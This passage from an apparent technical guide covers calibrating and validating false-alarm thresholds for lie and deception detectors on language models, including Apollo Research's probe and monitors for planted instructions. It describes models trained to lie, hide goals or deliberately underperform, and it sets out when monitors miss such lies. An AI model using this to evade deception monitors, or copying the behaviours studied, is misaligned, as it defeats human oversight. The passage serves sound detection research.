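The upward bias in the score shrinks as the test grows, but lie tests often have only a few dozen lies. This bias also adds to any gain from choosing the layer or the prompt on the same answers.

### A limit that holds with 95% confidence

The plain percentile fails so often because it leaves no margin for an unlucky sample. Tong and colleagues, and later Gao, use a rule that calculates this margin without assuming a shape for the score distribution. In this rule, *m* is the number of truthful calibration answers, α is the false-alarm budget, and δ is the accepted chance of exceeding that budget, which is 5% for 95% confidence.

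1. Sort the *m* scores from highest to lowest.
2. Take the *r*-th highest score as a possible threshold. The alarm flags only answers that score above it, so it would flag *r* − 1 of the calibration truths.
3. Find an upper bound on the true false-alarm rate at that threshold.
4. Repeat for other values of *r*, and keep the largest one whose bound is within the budget. A larger *r* means a lower threshold, which catches more lies.

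The third step works by replacing each score with the share of all truthful answers that score higher. If there are no ties, this share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 for a randomly drawn truthful answer. The *r*-th highest of *m* scores has the *r*-th smallest share, which follows a Beta(*r*, *m* − *r* + 1) distribution. This share is also the threshold's false-alarm rate. It averages *r*/(*m* + 1), and the bound is the 95th percentile of the Beta distribution.

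Counting gives the same answer. The true rate exceeds α only if fewer than *r* of the calibration truths came from the highest-scoring share α of all truths. The chance of this is

Σ C(*m*, *j*) α^*j* (1 − α)^(*m* − *j*), summed from *j* = 0 to *r* − 1.

With 100 calibration truths and a 5% budget, the chance of exceeding the budget is 0.6% if the threshold is the highest score, 3.7% if it is the second highest and 11.8% if it is the third. The rule therefore sets the threshold at the second highest. A plain percentile would set it at the sixth highest, leaving five truths above it, and would exceed the budget 62% of the time.

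The margin lowers the catch rate. A threshold at the second highest of 100 scores has an average false-alarm rate of 2%, well under the 5% allowed. For the alarm with bell curves two standard deviations apart, the catch rate is about 48% at 2% false alarms, compared with 64% at 5%. Calibrating on 1,000 truthful answers instead of 100 recovers most of the loss. The rule then picks the 39th highest score, which gives an average false-alarm rate of 3.9% and a catch rate of about 59%.

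### How many truthful answers the rule needs

The strictest threshold the rule can choose is the highest calibration score. The true rate there exceeds α only if none of the *m* truths came from the top share α, which has a probability of (1 − α)^*m*. The rule can set a threshold only if this is at most δ. Taking logarithms, and reversing the inequality because log(1 − α) is negative, gives

*m* ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

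| False-alarm budget | Fewest truthful answers for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 3% | 99 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Tong and colleagues give the same formula, but two of their examples are swapped. A 10% budget at 95% confidence needs 29 answers, and a 5% budget at 90% confidence needs 45.

With fewer answers than this, the rule does not set a threshold. Gao tested a monitor that predicted when a web-browsing agent would fail its task. It had an AUROC of 0.874, but the calibration data contained only 23 independent cases without a failure. If the threshold is set at the highest of 23 scores, the false-alarm rate has a 31% chance of exceeding 5% and a 9% chance of exceeding 10%. Gao's procedure therefore set the threshold to infinity, so the monitor could never raise an alarm.

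Such a monitor has a false-alarm rate of zero, but that rate doesn't measure how good it is. Gao reports this case as an abstention rather than a success or a failure. The tester can collect more truthful answers, or accept a larger false-alarm budget or a lower confidence level, though the last two change the pass criterion.

The number of calibration cases also explains some of Gao's results at the 5% budget.

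| What the monitor predicts | Calibration cases | Score used as threshold | 95% bound on false alarms | Average rate expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | 69 | Highest | 4.2% | 1.4% |
| Planted instructions carried out | 100 | 2nd highest | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| Refusals | 372 | 12th highest | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Web-agent failures | 23 | None | None | None |

With 69 calibration inputs, the threshold had to be the highest score, which helps explain why the high-stakes monitor flagged so few ordinary inputs on the test. A few hundred more ordinary inputs would probably have lowered the threshold and raised the catch rate without any change to the monitor.

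The choice of rule also affects whether an alarm can meet the specimen criterion given earlier. Its script sets the threshold from 1,000 truths, aiming for 3% false alarms, and the 95% bound calculated from another 1,000 truths in the test must also stay within 3%. This leaves room for 20 false alarms in the test. If both sets of truths come from the same source, the chance of meeting that requirement depends on the script's rule:

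| Rule in the script | Score used as threshold | Chance of at most 20 false alarms in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Plain percentile at 3% | 31st highest | 8% |
| 95% confidence of at most 3% | 21st highest | 50% |
| 95% confidence of at most 2% | 13th highest | 92% |

The company should therefore write a target of about 2% into the script. Otherwise it will probably fail an alarm that could have passed with a slightly higher threshold.

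### Tied scores and repeated questions

A judge model that grades answers from 0 to 10 gives many answers the same score. Suppose the second highest of 100 truthful answers scored 8, and so did eleven others. An alarm that flags grades of 8 or more would flag at least 12% of these truthful answers, despite a budget of 5%. If it flags only grades above 8, the guarantee still holds, because ties can then only make the true false-alarm rate lower than the bound. But the alarm may then miss many lies, because it flags only grades of 9 and 10.

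In theory, an alarm could use the rest of its budget by flagging a random share of the answers that score exactly at the threshold. *A Framework for Characterization of Optimal Decision Rules in Hypothesis-Testing Problems* includes this step in the best possible test. An operator would have trouble defending it, because the alarm could flag one of two identical answers and pass the other. A judge that gives finer grades would be better.

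Gao's code originally flagged scores equal to the threshold, and Gao corrected this only after the test. No test score equalled a threshold, so the correction did not change the results.

The guarantee also requires each calibration truth to be an independent draw. Suppose the 100 truths are 20 questions, each worded in five ways, and the alarm gives all five versions of a question almost the same score. The second highest score then comes from the same question as the highest, so the threshold is effectively the highest of only 20 independent scores. The chance of exceeding a 5% budget is 36%, compared with 3.7% under the formula for 100 independent truths.

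A tester can avoid this by keeping one score for each question, conversation or task. Gao used the highest score among the safe attempts at each task. The limit then applies to how often a task with safe attempts would trigger a false alarm on at least one of them.

The confidence level applies to one alarm with one threshold. If a tester sets separate thresholds for 20 topics, each with 95% confidence, one of them may well exceed its budget. The limit applies to the average over all truthful answers, so the false-alarm rate can be high on a rare topic if it is low elsewhere. The limit also assumes that truthful answers in use come from the same source as those used for calibration, which is often untrue.

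### Neyman–Pearson classification and conformal risk control

The rule with the 95% guarantee belongs to Neyman–Pearson classification, which aims to catch as many positive cases as possible while keeping the false-alarm rate within a set limit. This doesn't require a base rate, which is unknown for lie alarms.

Tong and colleagues designed their version to work with any method that produces a score. It trains the method on all the positive cases and half the negative ones, then uses the other half to set the threshold. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) notes that the minimum sample size applies only to this second half. More training data can raise the catch rate, but it doesn't help guarantee the false-alarm rate.

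The guarantee covers only the false-alarm rate. An alarm may satisfy it and still miss almost every lie, so the tester has to measure the catch rate separately. Tong and colleagues also describe a version that splits the data several times and takes a majority vote. This version kept the false-alarm rate within budget in their simulations, but their proof covers only a single split.

The same method can limit missed lies instead, which would suit an alarm used as a first filter. Tong and colleagues applied it to forecasts of state-led mass killings, where a miss is worse than a false alarm. Only 60 of their 6,365 records preceded a mass killing. For a lie alarm, the tester would sort the scores of known lies and put the threshold below nearly all of them. Guaranteeing a catch rate of at least 80% with 95% confidence takes at least 14 independent lies, since 0.8^14 is about 4.4%.

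Conformal risk control gives a weaker guarantee with fewer answers. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, limit the average of a loss, which can be any bounded measure of error that never rises as the system becomes more cautious. For false alarms, the loss is 1 when the alarm flags a truthful answer and 0 when it doesn't. Their formula then reduces to

(calibration truths above the threshold + 1) / (*m* + 1) ≤ α.

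The 1 in the numerator counts the next truthful answer as a false alarm, which provides a small margin. With *r* − 1 truthful answers above the threshold, the condition is *r*/(*m* + 1) ≤ α. A 5% limit on false alarms therefore requires at least 19 truthful answers, and a 1% limit requires at least 99.

The guarantee is about the average over all the calibration sets that the tester might have drawn. The set actually drawn may give a threshold that exceeds the budget. For 100 truths and a budget of 5%, the three percentile rules compare as follows:

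| Rule | Score used as threshold | Average false-alarm rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain percentile | 6th highest | 5.9% | 62% |
| Conformal risk control | 5th highest | 5.0% | 44% |
| Neyman–Pearson at 95% confidence | 2nd highest | 2.0% | 3.7% |

Experiments by Angelopoulos and colleagues show that a limit can hold on average and still be exceeded in individual cases. They applied the method to a program that marks growths in images of the gut, with a 10% limit on the share of each growth it missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.87%, as guaranteed, but the standard deviation was 1.14 percentage points, so many splits came out above 10%.

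A company that resets its threshold every week may care mostly about the average, because good and bad weeks tend to balance out, but one that keeps the same threshold for a year has more reason to want the Neyman–Pearson guarantee. Conformal risk control also needs a slightly weaker assumption, since the answers need not be fully independent as long as the order in which they arrive carries no information.

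Neither method can guarantee a limit on total loss in the same way. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed lies, so the total can rise or fall. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their method can then miss its target by almost any amount. One repair, which *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) also describes, replaces each loss with its worst value at any higher threshold. This does not help a lie alarm, because some higher threshold misses every lie, so the repair would count every lie as missed at every threshold.

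### Apollo Research's deception probe

A tester can apply a sound rule to the wrong scores. In 2025, Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, presented a deception probe for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues tried two training datasets, one of contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive and one of replies in simple role-play scenarios.

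Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the version of the probe trained on contrasting instructions. Each training example has a system prompt with an instruction to be honest or deceptive, followed by a statement of fact with its last five words removed. They trained the probe on the model's activations at one layer for the last five remaining tokens. In use, the probe scores every token of a reply, except any written reasoning, and averages those scores to score the whole reply.

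Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probes on a model that concealed insider trading, deliberately did badly on safety tests, or played a dishonest car salesman. The AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. The probes caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive replies with the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat unrelated to deception.

The two results use different truthful answers. The AUROC compares deceptive replies with honest ones from the evaluation data, while the 1% applies only to ordinary chat. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledge that the probe sometimes reacts to the topic of deception, and consider its performance too weak for a robust defence.

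Cooney and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, could reproduce the reported performance only by copying an apparent discrepancy in the released code. The alarm scores a reply by averaging its token scores, so its threshold should be the 99th percentile of those averages across the calibration replies. The code instead used the 99th percentile of the individual token scores, pooled from all the replies. Correcting this caused the drop from 96% to 73.2% mentioned earlier. That drop is on the role-playing test, the only test for which they give a corrected figure.

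The two percentiles differ partly because averaging evens out extreme scores. Suppose every truthful reply has 200 tokens, and the token scores are spread evenly between 0 and 2. The 99th percentile of the token scores is 1.98. If the tokens vary independently, nearly every reply averages close to 1, and the 99th percentile of the reply averages is about 1.1. The pooled threshold of 1.98 is then much too high and misses lies that average 1.5.

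But a threshold that was too high can't explain the fall from 96% to 73.2%. If correcting the threshold lowered the catch rate, the corrected threshold must be higher than the original. Cooney and colleagues don't explain the increase, but differences in reply length could produce it. Suppose the calibration set has 980 of those long replies and 20 short ones of five tokens each, and every token in the short replies scores 3.

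| Way of taking the top 1% | What it contains | Threshold | Truthful replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of 196,100 tokens | 100 tokens from short replies, 1,861 from long ones | About 2 | 20 of 1,000 |
| Of 1,000 replies | 10 short replies | 3 | None |

The short replies are 2% of the replies but only 0.05% of the tokens, so they have almost no effect on the pooled percentile. The pooled threshold flags all 20 short replies, twice the intended number, and it also catches lies with an average score of 2.5, which the correct threshold misses. Even if all replies were equally long, a few extreme tokens could have a similar effect by raising the averages of some replies.

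The error does not change the probe's AUROCs, so it could not have been found from them. According to Cooney and colleagues, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had noted that the threshold was unstable and that small changes, such as using a different layer, could greatly alter the catch rate.

The probe's authors do not appear to have published a reply. Cooney and colleagues thank one of those authors, Bilal Chughtai, for discussions and feedback, but this doesn't show that he agrees with the correction.

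Developers now distribute probes with a threshold already set. The AI Security Institute's *lie detectors*, a software package for loading trained probes, includes a threshold described as "calibrated to ~1% FPR". A user can check this claim by running the complete alarm on 1,000 independent truthful replies and counting how many it flags. If the false positive rate (FPR) is really 1%, the alarm will flag 10 replies on average, and the chance that it flags 20 or more is only about 0.3%.

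## Whether the threshold holds on other topics, models and tasks

A check on 1,000 truthful replies shows only whether a threshold suits replies of that kind. On another topic, model or task, the alarm's scores may all move up or down together, so that lies still outscore truths but the threshold is in the wrong place. Or lies may stop outscoring truths, and then no threshold works well.

### How each failure shows in the numbers

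At a threshold of 40, the invented alarm with twenty answers caught nine of ten lies and flagged three of ten truths. Suppose its operator keeps that threshold for a new topic, again with ten truths and ten lies. The table compares three possible outcomes.

| Scores on the new topic | AUROC | Catch rate at 40 | False-alarm rate at 40 | Balanced accuracy at 40 | Best balanced accuracy at any threshold |
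|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 0.865 | 90% | 30% | 80% | 85% |
| Every score halved, then raised by 50 | 0.865 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 85% |
| Lies score like truths | 0.50 | 30% | 30% | 50% | 55% |
| Lies score below most truths | 0.16 | 0% | 30% | 35% | 50% |

In the last two rows, the truths have the same scores as before. The lies score 2, 5, 10, 18, 23, 24, 30, 50, 70 and 90 in one row, and 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9, 10, 13 and 22 in the other.

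The second and third rows have the same balanced accuracy, but only the second is easy to fix. Moving its threshold from 40 to 70 restores the original catch rate and false-alarm rate. In the third row, the best threshold gains five percentage points, about as much as chance would produce. The operator could fix the fourth row by flagging low scores instead of high ones, but would need labelled lies to discover that the ranking had reversed. This change would also make the alarm fail on any topic where it still worked.

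The false-alarm rate stays at 30% in the last two rows, so an operator who checks only truthful answers would notice that the scores had shifted but not that they no longer separated lies from truthful answers.

### Aletheia's Quest

Two research groups, Cadenza Labs and the National Deep Inference Fabric, ran Aletheia's Quest, the July 2026 contest that EleutherAI entered. The 19 teams had to detect lies by models from three families (Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3 and Nemotron 3 Super), including versions fine-tuned to lie in different styles. Each entry gave every transcript a score and a yes/no verdict, so the organisers could calculate AUROC from the scores and balanced accuracy from the verdicts.

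They also published results for baseline alarms that the teams had to beat. On one of the two validation datasets, called Iris, three baseline probes ranked the Qwen transcripts much better than they classified them:

| Baseline probe | AUROC | Balanced accuracy | Some threshold must reach at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.950 | 0.635 | 0.84 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.989 | 0.818 | 0.93 |
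| Did-you-lie probe | 0.854 | 0.500 | 0.73 |

The last column applies the earlier lower bound on the best balanced accuracy. Better thresholds therefore existed for all three probes, but finding them would have required the labelled answers. If the figures average several fine-tuned versions of Qwen, each version may have needed its own threshold.

EleutherAI's account doesn't explain how the organisers set the baselines' thresholds, so the cause of the gap is unknown. The scores may have shifted between the calibration data and Iris, or the thresholds may have been poor from the start. The account also doesn't give the two error rates separately. With a balanced accuracy of 0.635, the mean probe could have caught 27% of lies with no false alarms, or caught every lie and flagged 73% of the truths.

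The same probes also failed to rank lies reliably above truths elsewhere in the contest. On Iris, the did-you-lie probe's AUROC was 0.491 for Nemotron and 0.338 for Gemma, whose lies tended to score lower than its truths. On the other dataset, Notus, the three probes had AUROCs between 0.480 and 0.617 for Qwen. A new threshold would probably have helped little in any of these cases.

EleutherAI's text-only alarm had an AUROC of 0.923 on the Nemotron transcripts in Notus. With an AUROC that high, some threshold must give a balanced accuracy of at least 0.80, but the threshold EleutherAI used gave only 0.762.

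For the first three weeks, the organisers ranked teams by balanced accuracy. They then switched to AUROC, so a badly placed threshold no longer lowered a team's rank. EleutherAI does not explain the change, but notes how much the choice of measure matters. By AUROC, the organisers' baseline judge model had nearly solved Iris before anyone competed, averaging 0.961, while its balanced accuracy was 0.821.

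An operator needs an alarm that ranks lies above honest answers and a threshold that works on answers not used to choose it. AUROC measures only the ranking. Comparing alarms by AUROC can still make sense if operators can easily reset the threshold, because a poor ranking is harder to fix.

### A 10% threshold that flagged 18.7%

In Gao's test on planted instructions, a carefully set threshold failed on new tasks. The test used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks in which an AI agent reads data containing an attacker's instructions. For a false-alarm limit of 10%, the rule with the 95% guarantee set the threshold at the fifth highest of 100 calibration scores, with an upper bound of 8.9% on the false-alarm rate.

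The main activation monitor raised false alarms on 14 of 75 test cases (18.7%), when about four were expected. The test used different user tasks from the calibration set. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same source, as the guarantee assumes, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would have been 0.17%, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

At the stricter threshold for the 5% limit, which was the second highest calibration score, the same monitor raised no false alarms. The range between the two thresholds therefore held three of the 100 calibration cases but 14 of the 75 test cases. Safe cases had clustered in this range, just below the top, rather than all shifting upward by a similar amount. The 5% result alone would not have shown this.

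A better threshold would have restored the false-alarm rate, but the monitor would still have caught too few attacks to be useful. At the looser threshold it caught 53% of the attacks it should have caught, and at the stricter one it caught 5%, so any threshold between the two would have caught well under the required 80%.

A monitor that read only text, rather than activations, had the same problem and raised false alarms on 20% of the same cases. Averages over all the tasks can hide where false alarms occur. At the stricter threshold, the text monitor's overall false alarm rate was 2.7%, but both of its false alarms came from tasks in the workplace chat program Slack, where the rate was 14%.

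Thresholds sometimes carry over. Gao's activation monitor for refusals was tested on 762 requests that were absent from its training data but came from the same benchmark. The thresholds set for false-alarm rates of 5% and 10% produced rates of 1.8% and 6.4%.

### One calibration rule on nine models

Hollinsworth and colleagues set thresholds for lie-detecting probes on nine models of very different sizes, aiming for a 5% false-alarm rate. They set each probe's threshold using 2,500 honest transcripts held back from training, most of them written by other models or the researchers. They then tested the probes on two new kinds of lie.

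In one test, a multiple-choice question came with a note saying which option the answer key marked as correct. Sometimes this was the option the model would have chosen anyway, and sometimes it was another one, which the model then argued for. The researchers asked the model whether it would have given the same answer without the key and inserted "Yes" as its reply, which was true in the first case and false in the second.

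On seven of the nine models, the largest probe flagged 53% to 97% of the false replies and 0% to 7% of the true ones. On the two models with the fewest active parameters, Qwen3.5-2B and Nemotron-3 Nano, that probe and another that reads the whole final exchange flagged 20% to 97% of the true replies.

The other test used politically sensitive questions that Chinese models often answer falsely. On the Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, the largest probe had a false-alarm rate of 4% or less. On Qwen3.5-2B, three of the four probes flagged most of the honest answers. All four also separated lies from honest answers only weakly on that model, with AUROCs between 0.61 and 0.80, so a higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed many lies.

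Kimi K3, the largest model, had the opposite problem. The two probes that read a single token caught only 43% and 17% of the lies, while the other two flagged every deceptive answer and no honest one. All four had AUROCs of at least 0.98, so the thresholds for the single-token probes were apparently too high for this model. The AUROCs and detection rates are not exactly comparable, because the AUROC used the difference between the scores for "Yes" and "No" replies, while the threshold applied to the score for "Yes" alone.

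These false-alarm rates rest on less evidence than the number of answers suggests. The honest political answers came from between 2 and 22 questions, depending on the model. The researchers also left out the 81% to 92% of answers that their judge model had not rated clearly truthful or clearly deceptive.

A separate experiment with models that deny a hidden goal shows why one number can't be the threshold for every model. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a probe for each model. A false denial by a model that invents citations scored +10.31, and one by a model that promotes itself scored −8.14, although both probes had AUROCs above 0.90. To measure catch rates, the researchers therefore set each model's threshold from its own honest answers.

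An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, ranked lies above honest denials with AUROCs from 0.80 to 1.00 on eight models. But on five of those models it scored most lies below 0.5, the obvious default threshold, so an operator using that threshold would have missed them.

### When lies stop outscoring truths

EleutherAI's team trained more than ten linear probes during the contest. A probe would often do well on the development data, then drop to chance on the leaderboard's datasets or reverse, scoring lies lower than truths. Afterwards the team ran the five probes it still had on a wide collection of deception datasets. Each did very well on some datasets and had a statistically significant reversal on at least one.

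The team thinks the probes find real signals connected with lying, but that a signal's meaning changes with context. Its final entry used only one linear probe, and counted that probe's result only when the transcript involved software tools and a judge model had found no factual claims to check.

Hopkins and colleagues studied loss of ranking more systematically, using whole language models instead of small probes. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to read a transcript and answer whether it contained a lie. They trained on half the types of lie and tested on all of them. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training, but levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, barely better than prompting the same model without fine-tuning.

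The researchers chose AUROC because it doesn't depend on where the threshold is set, so a misplaced threshold can't explain this fall. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, an operator who accepts 5% false alarms would catch 75% of lies with an AUROC of 0.95, but only 18% to 24% with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.75. Catching 80% at that false-alarm rate would take an AUROC of about 0.96.

How well training transferred to other types of lie depended on how similar the lies looked. Training on cases where a model denied that it could make pictures out of text characters helped detect deliberately bad chess moves, since both involve a claim of inability. Training on factual lies did not help with role-play. Combining more datasets did not improve results on unfamiliar types. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 training examples and was limited to familiar types.

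Some of the fall may come from the doubtful labels described earlier, because even a good lie detector would score badly against wrong labels.

### From prompted lies to trained ones

Cooney and colleagues found both failures at once. They compared models prompted to lie with models trained to keep a secret and deny it, and set each alarm's threshold to flag 1% of ordinary chat. The table gives medians, and its last column applies the AUROC bound to the trained models.

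| Alarm | AUROC, told to lie | AUROC, trained to lie | Balanced accuracy, told to lie | Balanced accuracy, trained to lie | Best thresholds must reach at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research's probe, rebuilt | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Did-you-lie probe | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.56 |

Part of the rebuilt Apollo probe's loss came from its threshold. Setting the best threshold for each model would have raised its median balanced accuracy from 0.52 to at least 0.65, though a return to 0.85 is unlikely given its AUROC of 0.75. The did-you-lie probe fell from 0.81 to 0.65, but that already matched the minimum guaranteed with the best thresholds, so there is no sign that a misplaced threshold caused the fall.

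These thresholds were set on ordinary chat and may be too low for honest answers to an auditor's questions. According to *All Science Papers*, Apollo Research's summary of its work, the company's probe goes off far less on chat unrelated to deception.

To find out whether the training caused the drop, Cooney and colleagues gave an ordinary Qwen model a prompt containing the same secret about the user's gender. The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy was still only 0.50 and the unrelated-questions method's was 0.51, so the subject and style of the lie were enough to make both fail. The did-you-lie probe reached 0.85, which suggests that its drop on the trained model came from the training. The comparison used only one base model.

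Some alarms can avoid this fall. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their largest probe on the same seven kinds of secret-keeping model and report a median AUROC of 0.94, against 0.75 for the did-you-lie probe. Their probe read more layers and tokens, and they trained it on about 163,000 transcripts. The two teams also used different questions and honest comparisons, so not all of the gain is due to the probe.

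Their weakest result was on a model that deliberately does badly at maths. The AUROC was 0.63 when the researchers just asked the model about this hidden habit, and 0.93 when the conversation first included a maths question that it had answered badly on purpose. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that the model doesn't always believe it has the habit until it has just displayed it. If so, some of its denials without the maths question were not lies, and better labels would raise the score more than a better alarm would.

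### Resetting the threshold where the alarm is used

The easiest way to correct for shifted scores is to recalibrate the alarm by setting a new threshold from truthful answers collected where it will run. This takes at least 59 answers for a 5% limit on false alarms and at least 299 for a 1% limit, and the operator has to collect new answers for each deployment.

If lies are rare, the operator may not need to label the answers. Suppose that 1% of the answers are lies, the AUROC is 0.95, and the scores follow bell curves of equal width. Setting the threshold to flag 5% of all answers, instead of 5% of honest ones, lowers the catch rate from about 75% to 73%. If the limit is 1%, the catch rate falls further, from about 50% to 42%, because lies make up much of the flagged 1%. In both cases the false-alarm rate ends up slightly below its limit, which is safer than exceeding it. This shortcut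 is unsuitable for questioning a model about its goals, where half the answers might be lies.

Hollinsworth and colleagues use another method that needs no labels. They score the same transcript twice, once with "Yes" and once with "No" inserted as the reply to a follow-up question, and subtract one score from the other. Anything in the conversation that raises both scores equally cancels out. Their threshold tests on hinted and political answers used the "Yes" score alone, so those tests don't show whether the subtraction would have kept false alarms near 5%.

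### Separate thresholds and separate probes

Setting a separate threshold for each topic can solve the problem of honest answers on one topic scoring as high as lies on another, but more topics require more truthful answers. With 20 topics and a 5% limit, an operator needs 59 truthful answers per topic, or 1,180 in total. For 95% confidence that all 20 limits hold at once, the operator needs 117 per topic, or 2,340 in total. Gao did not attempt separate limits for AgentDojo's groups of tasks because several had too few cases.

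The usual proposal for lost ranking is to use several specialised probes. *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026) found that the choice of honest and deceptive training instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in probe performance. It recommends a probe for each kind of deception an organisation worries about, instead of one universal detector. EleutherAI's team reached a similar view after the contest, and suggests adding small probes for simpler facts, such as whether a reply is unusually short or the model changed its answer partway through.

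The evidence for specialisation is still mixed. Cooney and colleagues retrained the Apollo probe on that paper's more varied data and tested it on many kinds of prompted lie. Median balanced accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.84 to 0.92 on one Qwen model and fell from 0.95 to 0.82 on another. But they used one probe for every kind of lie, so this doesn't test the recommendation to match each probe to one kind.

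Specialised probes also have to share the allowance for false alarms. If five probes check the same answers and their false alarms never coincide, a 5% limit leaves 1% for each. If the scores of lies and truthful answers follow bell curves of equal width, a specialised probe then needs an AUROC of about 0.983 to catch the same share of its own kind of lie as a general probe with an AUROC of 0.95 catches at a 5% false alarm rate. Each probe also needs separate lies of its own kind for training and testing. All five can use the same truthful answers, and 59 are enough if the operator combines the probes into one score and sets a single 5% threshold on it.

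### Rechecking an alarm in use

An operator can watch for shifted scores by counting flags. Suppose 1% of answers are lies, and the alarm flags 80% of the lies and 5% of the honest answers. It then flags 5.75% of all answers. If its false-alarm rate rises to the 18.7% seen on AgentDojo, it flags about 19% of all answers.

If the alarm instead stops ranking lies above honest answers and catches only 5% of lies, the flagged share falls from 5.75% to 5%, which would look like ordinary variation on most systems. Detecting this failure requires fresh lies. A recheck with 20 independent lies would reveal a large fall in the catch rate, though it would miss a small one. An alarm that catches 80% of lies has only a 0.3% chance of catching 10 or fewer of the 20, and one whose catch rate has fallen to 30% has less than a 2% chance of catching more than 10.

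Resetting the threshold at each recheck creates more chances of exceeding the limit. With 95% confidence in each threshold, an operator who sets a new one every week for a year should be prepared for two or three of the 52 to exceed the limit, even if nothing else has changed. The threshold also needs rechecking whenever the model is updated, because the alarm may score the new version's answers differently.

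The 20 lies are harder to obtain than the truthful answers. If 1% of answers are lies, someone would have to check about 2,000 ordinary answers to find 20. Telling the model to lie is faster, but the results on models trained to lie show that an alarm can catch prompted lies and miss other lies.

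## Counting and reporting false alarms on correct answers

The tester now runs the frozen alarm on the sealed test set and calculates the false-alarm rate by dividing the number of truthful answers it flags by the total number of truthful answers in the set. Researchers count both numbers in different ways, and the choice of method can change the rate several-fold.

### Flagged truths over all truths

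Suppose a test has 700 truths and 300 lies, and the alarm flags 35 of the truths. The false-alarm rate is 35/700, or 5%. Dividing by all 1,000 answers would give 3.5%, and the tester could lower that figure further just by adding lies to the test.

Some papers report a measure that is easy to mistake for the false-alarm rate. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses "flag-rate bias", the share of all answers flagged minus the share that are hallucinations. It shows whether an alarm flags too often overall, but it can be zero even when the alarm makes many errors. For example, if 200 of 1,000 answers are false and the alarm flags 200 answers, half of them wrongly, the bias is zero. But the alarm has flagged 100 of the 800 true answers, a false-alarm rate of 12.5%.

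The tester also has to decide what to do when the alarm gives no usable output. In *MedPhysBench*, Nusrat (2026) had 12 language models check calculations of the kind that set a patient's radiation dose. Half the calculations were correct and half contained one planted error. A false alarm was a correct calculation that the model judged wrong. One model, Mistral Large 3, gave no readable verdict on 9 of the 150 correct calculations. Nusrat kept these in the denominator without counting them as false alarms, which gave a false-alarm rate of 85%. Leaving them out would have given about 90%.

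The choice of how to count missing scores matters more for a good alarm. If an alarm flags 3 of 150 correct answers and gives no score for another 9, its false-alarm rate is 2% under Nusrat's rule. The rate is 8% under the specimen criterion given earlier, which counts a missing score as an error.

A false alarm rate also applies only to the material the alarm was given. The model gpt-oss-20b flagged 8 of 150 correct calculations (5.3%) when it was given a colleague's full working, and 58 of the same 150 (38.7%) when it was given only the final results.

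### Exact intervals

A test with no false alarms doesn't show that the true rate is zero. The usual way to express the uncertainty is the exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval. Its upper end is the true rate at which the observed count or a lower one would occur 2.5% of the time. Its lower end is the true rate at which the observed count or a higher one would occur 2.5% of the time.

For zero false alarms among 75 truths, the upper end is the rate *p* that solves

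(1 − *p*)^75 = 0.025,

which gives 4.8%. Gao reports exact intervals for the monitors of planted instructions, each tested on 75 cases that should not have raised an alarm:

| Monitor and intended limit | False alarms | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, 5% | 0 of 75 | 0% | 0% to 4.8% |
| Text, 5% | 2 of 75 | 2.7% | 0.3% to 9.3% |
| Activations, 10% | 14 of 75 | 18.7% | 10.6% to 29.3% |

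The text monitor's observed rate is well under its 5% limit, but the test can't rule out a true rate of 9%. In the last row, even the lower end of the interval is above the 10% limit.

A common shortcut calculates the 95% interval as *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the observed false alarm rate and *n* is the number of correct answers checked. It fails when false alarms are rare. With 0 false alarms in 75 answers, the interval runs from 0% to 0%, and with 2 in 75, it starts below zero.

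The exact interval leaves 2.5% on each side. A tester who cares only whether the rate is too high can put the whole 5% on the upper side, which lowers the upper limit for 0 of 75 from 4.8% to 3.9%. The earlier minimum of 59 truthful answers for a 5% limit uses this one-sided version, so testers should report which version they use. Both versions account only for sampling variation, not for wrong labels or for differences between the truthful answers tested and those the alarm will be used on.

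### Tests with few correct answers

A test with many questions can yield few correct answers. Mittal and Mittal (2026), in *Does the Ranking Hold?*, tested four hallucination detectors on two small models compressed to run on a phone or laptop. Each model answered 200 trivia questions from memory. One got 12 right and the other 5.

With five correct answers, a single false alarm gives a rate of 20%, and zero false alarms would still be consistent with a true rate of up to 52%. With 12 correct answers and no false alarms, that upper limit is 26%. Mittal and Mittal report AUROCs instead of false-alarm rates, but having so few correct answers makes those uncertain too. On the first model, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.69, with a 95% interval of 0.50 to 0.86, where 0.50 is no better than guessing.

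To collect 59 correct answers from each of these models, a tester would have to ask the first about 980 questions and the second about 2,360. Easier questions would produce correct answers faster, but the false-alarm rate would then be measured on easy questions. In *HalluScan* (2026), models hallucinated on 2.5% of commonsense questions and 93% of scientific ones. A hundred questions of each kind would yield about 97 correct commonsense answers and 7 correct scientific ones, so the combined false-alarm rate would be almost useless for estimating the rate on scientific questions.

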